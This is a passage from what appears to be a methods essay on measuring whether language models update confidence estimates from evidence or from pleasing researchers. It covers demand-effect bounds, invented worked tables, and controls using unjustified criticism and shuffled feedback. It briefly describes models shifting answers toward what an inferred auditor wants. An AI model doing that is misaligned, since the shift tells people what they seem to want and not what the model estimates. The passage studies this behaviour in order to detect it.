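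These hints moved behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. A stronger hint, which told people they would be doing the researchers a favour, moved it by 0.6. A later overview, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem in studies of people, and that bounds work well when doubts remain.

Language models might be more sensitive to such hints. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that standard tests of political bias partly measure how models adapt to whoever they infer is asking. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) has a design that others could copy. It gives a model a fixed summary of statistical results with either a neutral instruction or one that pushes the interpretation in one of two opposite directions, and repeats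 each combination 30 times.

Here is how the bounds would work for a model that sees four successes in a random sample of ten tasks. The figures are invented:

| | Researchers expect low estimates | No hint | Researchers expect high estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 67% | 70% | 74% |
| After the evidence | 50% | 55% | 61% |

Without hints, the estimate falls by 15 points. To bound the effect of the evidence, the researcher compares opposite corners of the table. The largest possible fall is 24 points, from 74% to 50%, and the smallest is 6 points, from 67% to 61%. Because even the smallest possible change is a fall, a wish to please the researchers can't explain the whole 15 points. It could have if the smallest possible change had been zero or a rise.

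One of the method's two assumptions is that the explicit hints are stronger than those already in the prompt. In the contract experiment, the instructions told models that failing an accepted contract meant they had been overconfident. A mild remark that the researchers expected high estimates might not outweigh that instruction, so a fair test would need an equally direct warning about turning down work the model could do.

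The other assumption is that participants don't do the opposite of what the researchers seem to want. de Quidt and colleagues found strong support for this in people, and their method still works if a few participants defy the hints. The assumption may be less safe for language models, because Llama moved against the pressure in *BeliefScope*. If a model's estimates are higher when the researchers expect low ones, the bounds are the wrong way round and the researchers shouldn't use them.

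### New tasks without feedback

A model that has learned from feedback should also make better estimates on tasks that nobody has commented on. Suppose two models each see the results of some practice tasks and then estimate their chances of solving the same 100 new tasks. Each solves 60. Before the practice, each estimated a 90% chance of solving each of 50 of the new tasks, of which it solves 32, and a 70% chance for each of the other 50, of which it solves 28.

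After the practice, the first model lowers every estimate by 20 percentage points. The second sorts the tasks differently. It gives 50 tasks an estimate of 80% and solves 40 of them, and it gives the other 50 an estimate of 40% and solves 20.

| | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models before practice | 80% | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
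| First model after practice | 60% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Second model after practice | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Mean confidence falls by 20 points in both cases, and both signed gaps close. But only the second model got better at predicting which tasks it will solve. A general instruction to be less confident couldn't have produced that improvement, because it wouldn't specify which estimates to lower. In the contract experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more like the first model, since its average estimate fell but its AUROC didn't improve.

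The first model may still have learned from its results. If the practice tasks were a random sample and it solved 60% of them, it was right to lower its average confidence to 60%. To find out whether it was responding to the results or just to criticism, the researcher can give another copy an equally critical message with results that don't justify lowering its confidence. If that copy also lowers its confidence by 20 points, criticism alone was enough to cause the drop. The new tasks should also include some on which the model was underconfident, since a uniform cut would make those estimates worse.

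The improvement in AUROC needs a control too. If the user had said "you always fail at tasks involving dates", the second model could have improved by applying that rule without checking whether it was true. The practice feedback should therefore consist only of results. The researcher can then shuffle the results among the practice tasks for another copy of the model. That copy will see the same overall success rate, so its mean confidence should still fall, but it can't learn from the results which kinds of task it can do. If its AUROC rises just as much, the second model's improvement didn't come from learning which tasks it had solved.

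Within a single conversation, earlier feedback stays in the model's context, so a compliant model could keep obeying it on the new tasks. The copies with unjustified criticism and shuffled results are therefore needed even though nobody comments on the new tasks.

The test also needs many tasks. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the second model's improvement in AUROC, from 0.54 to 0.71, would run from roughly 0.03 to 0.30. With 30 tasks, the interval would include zero.
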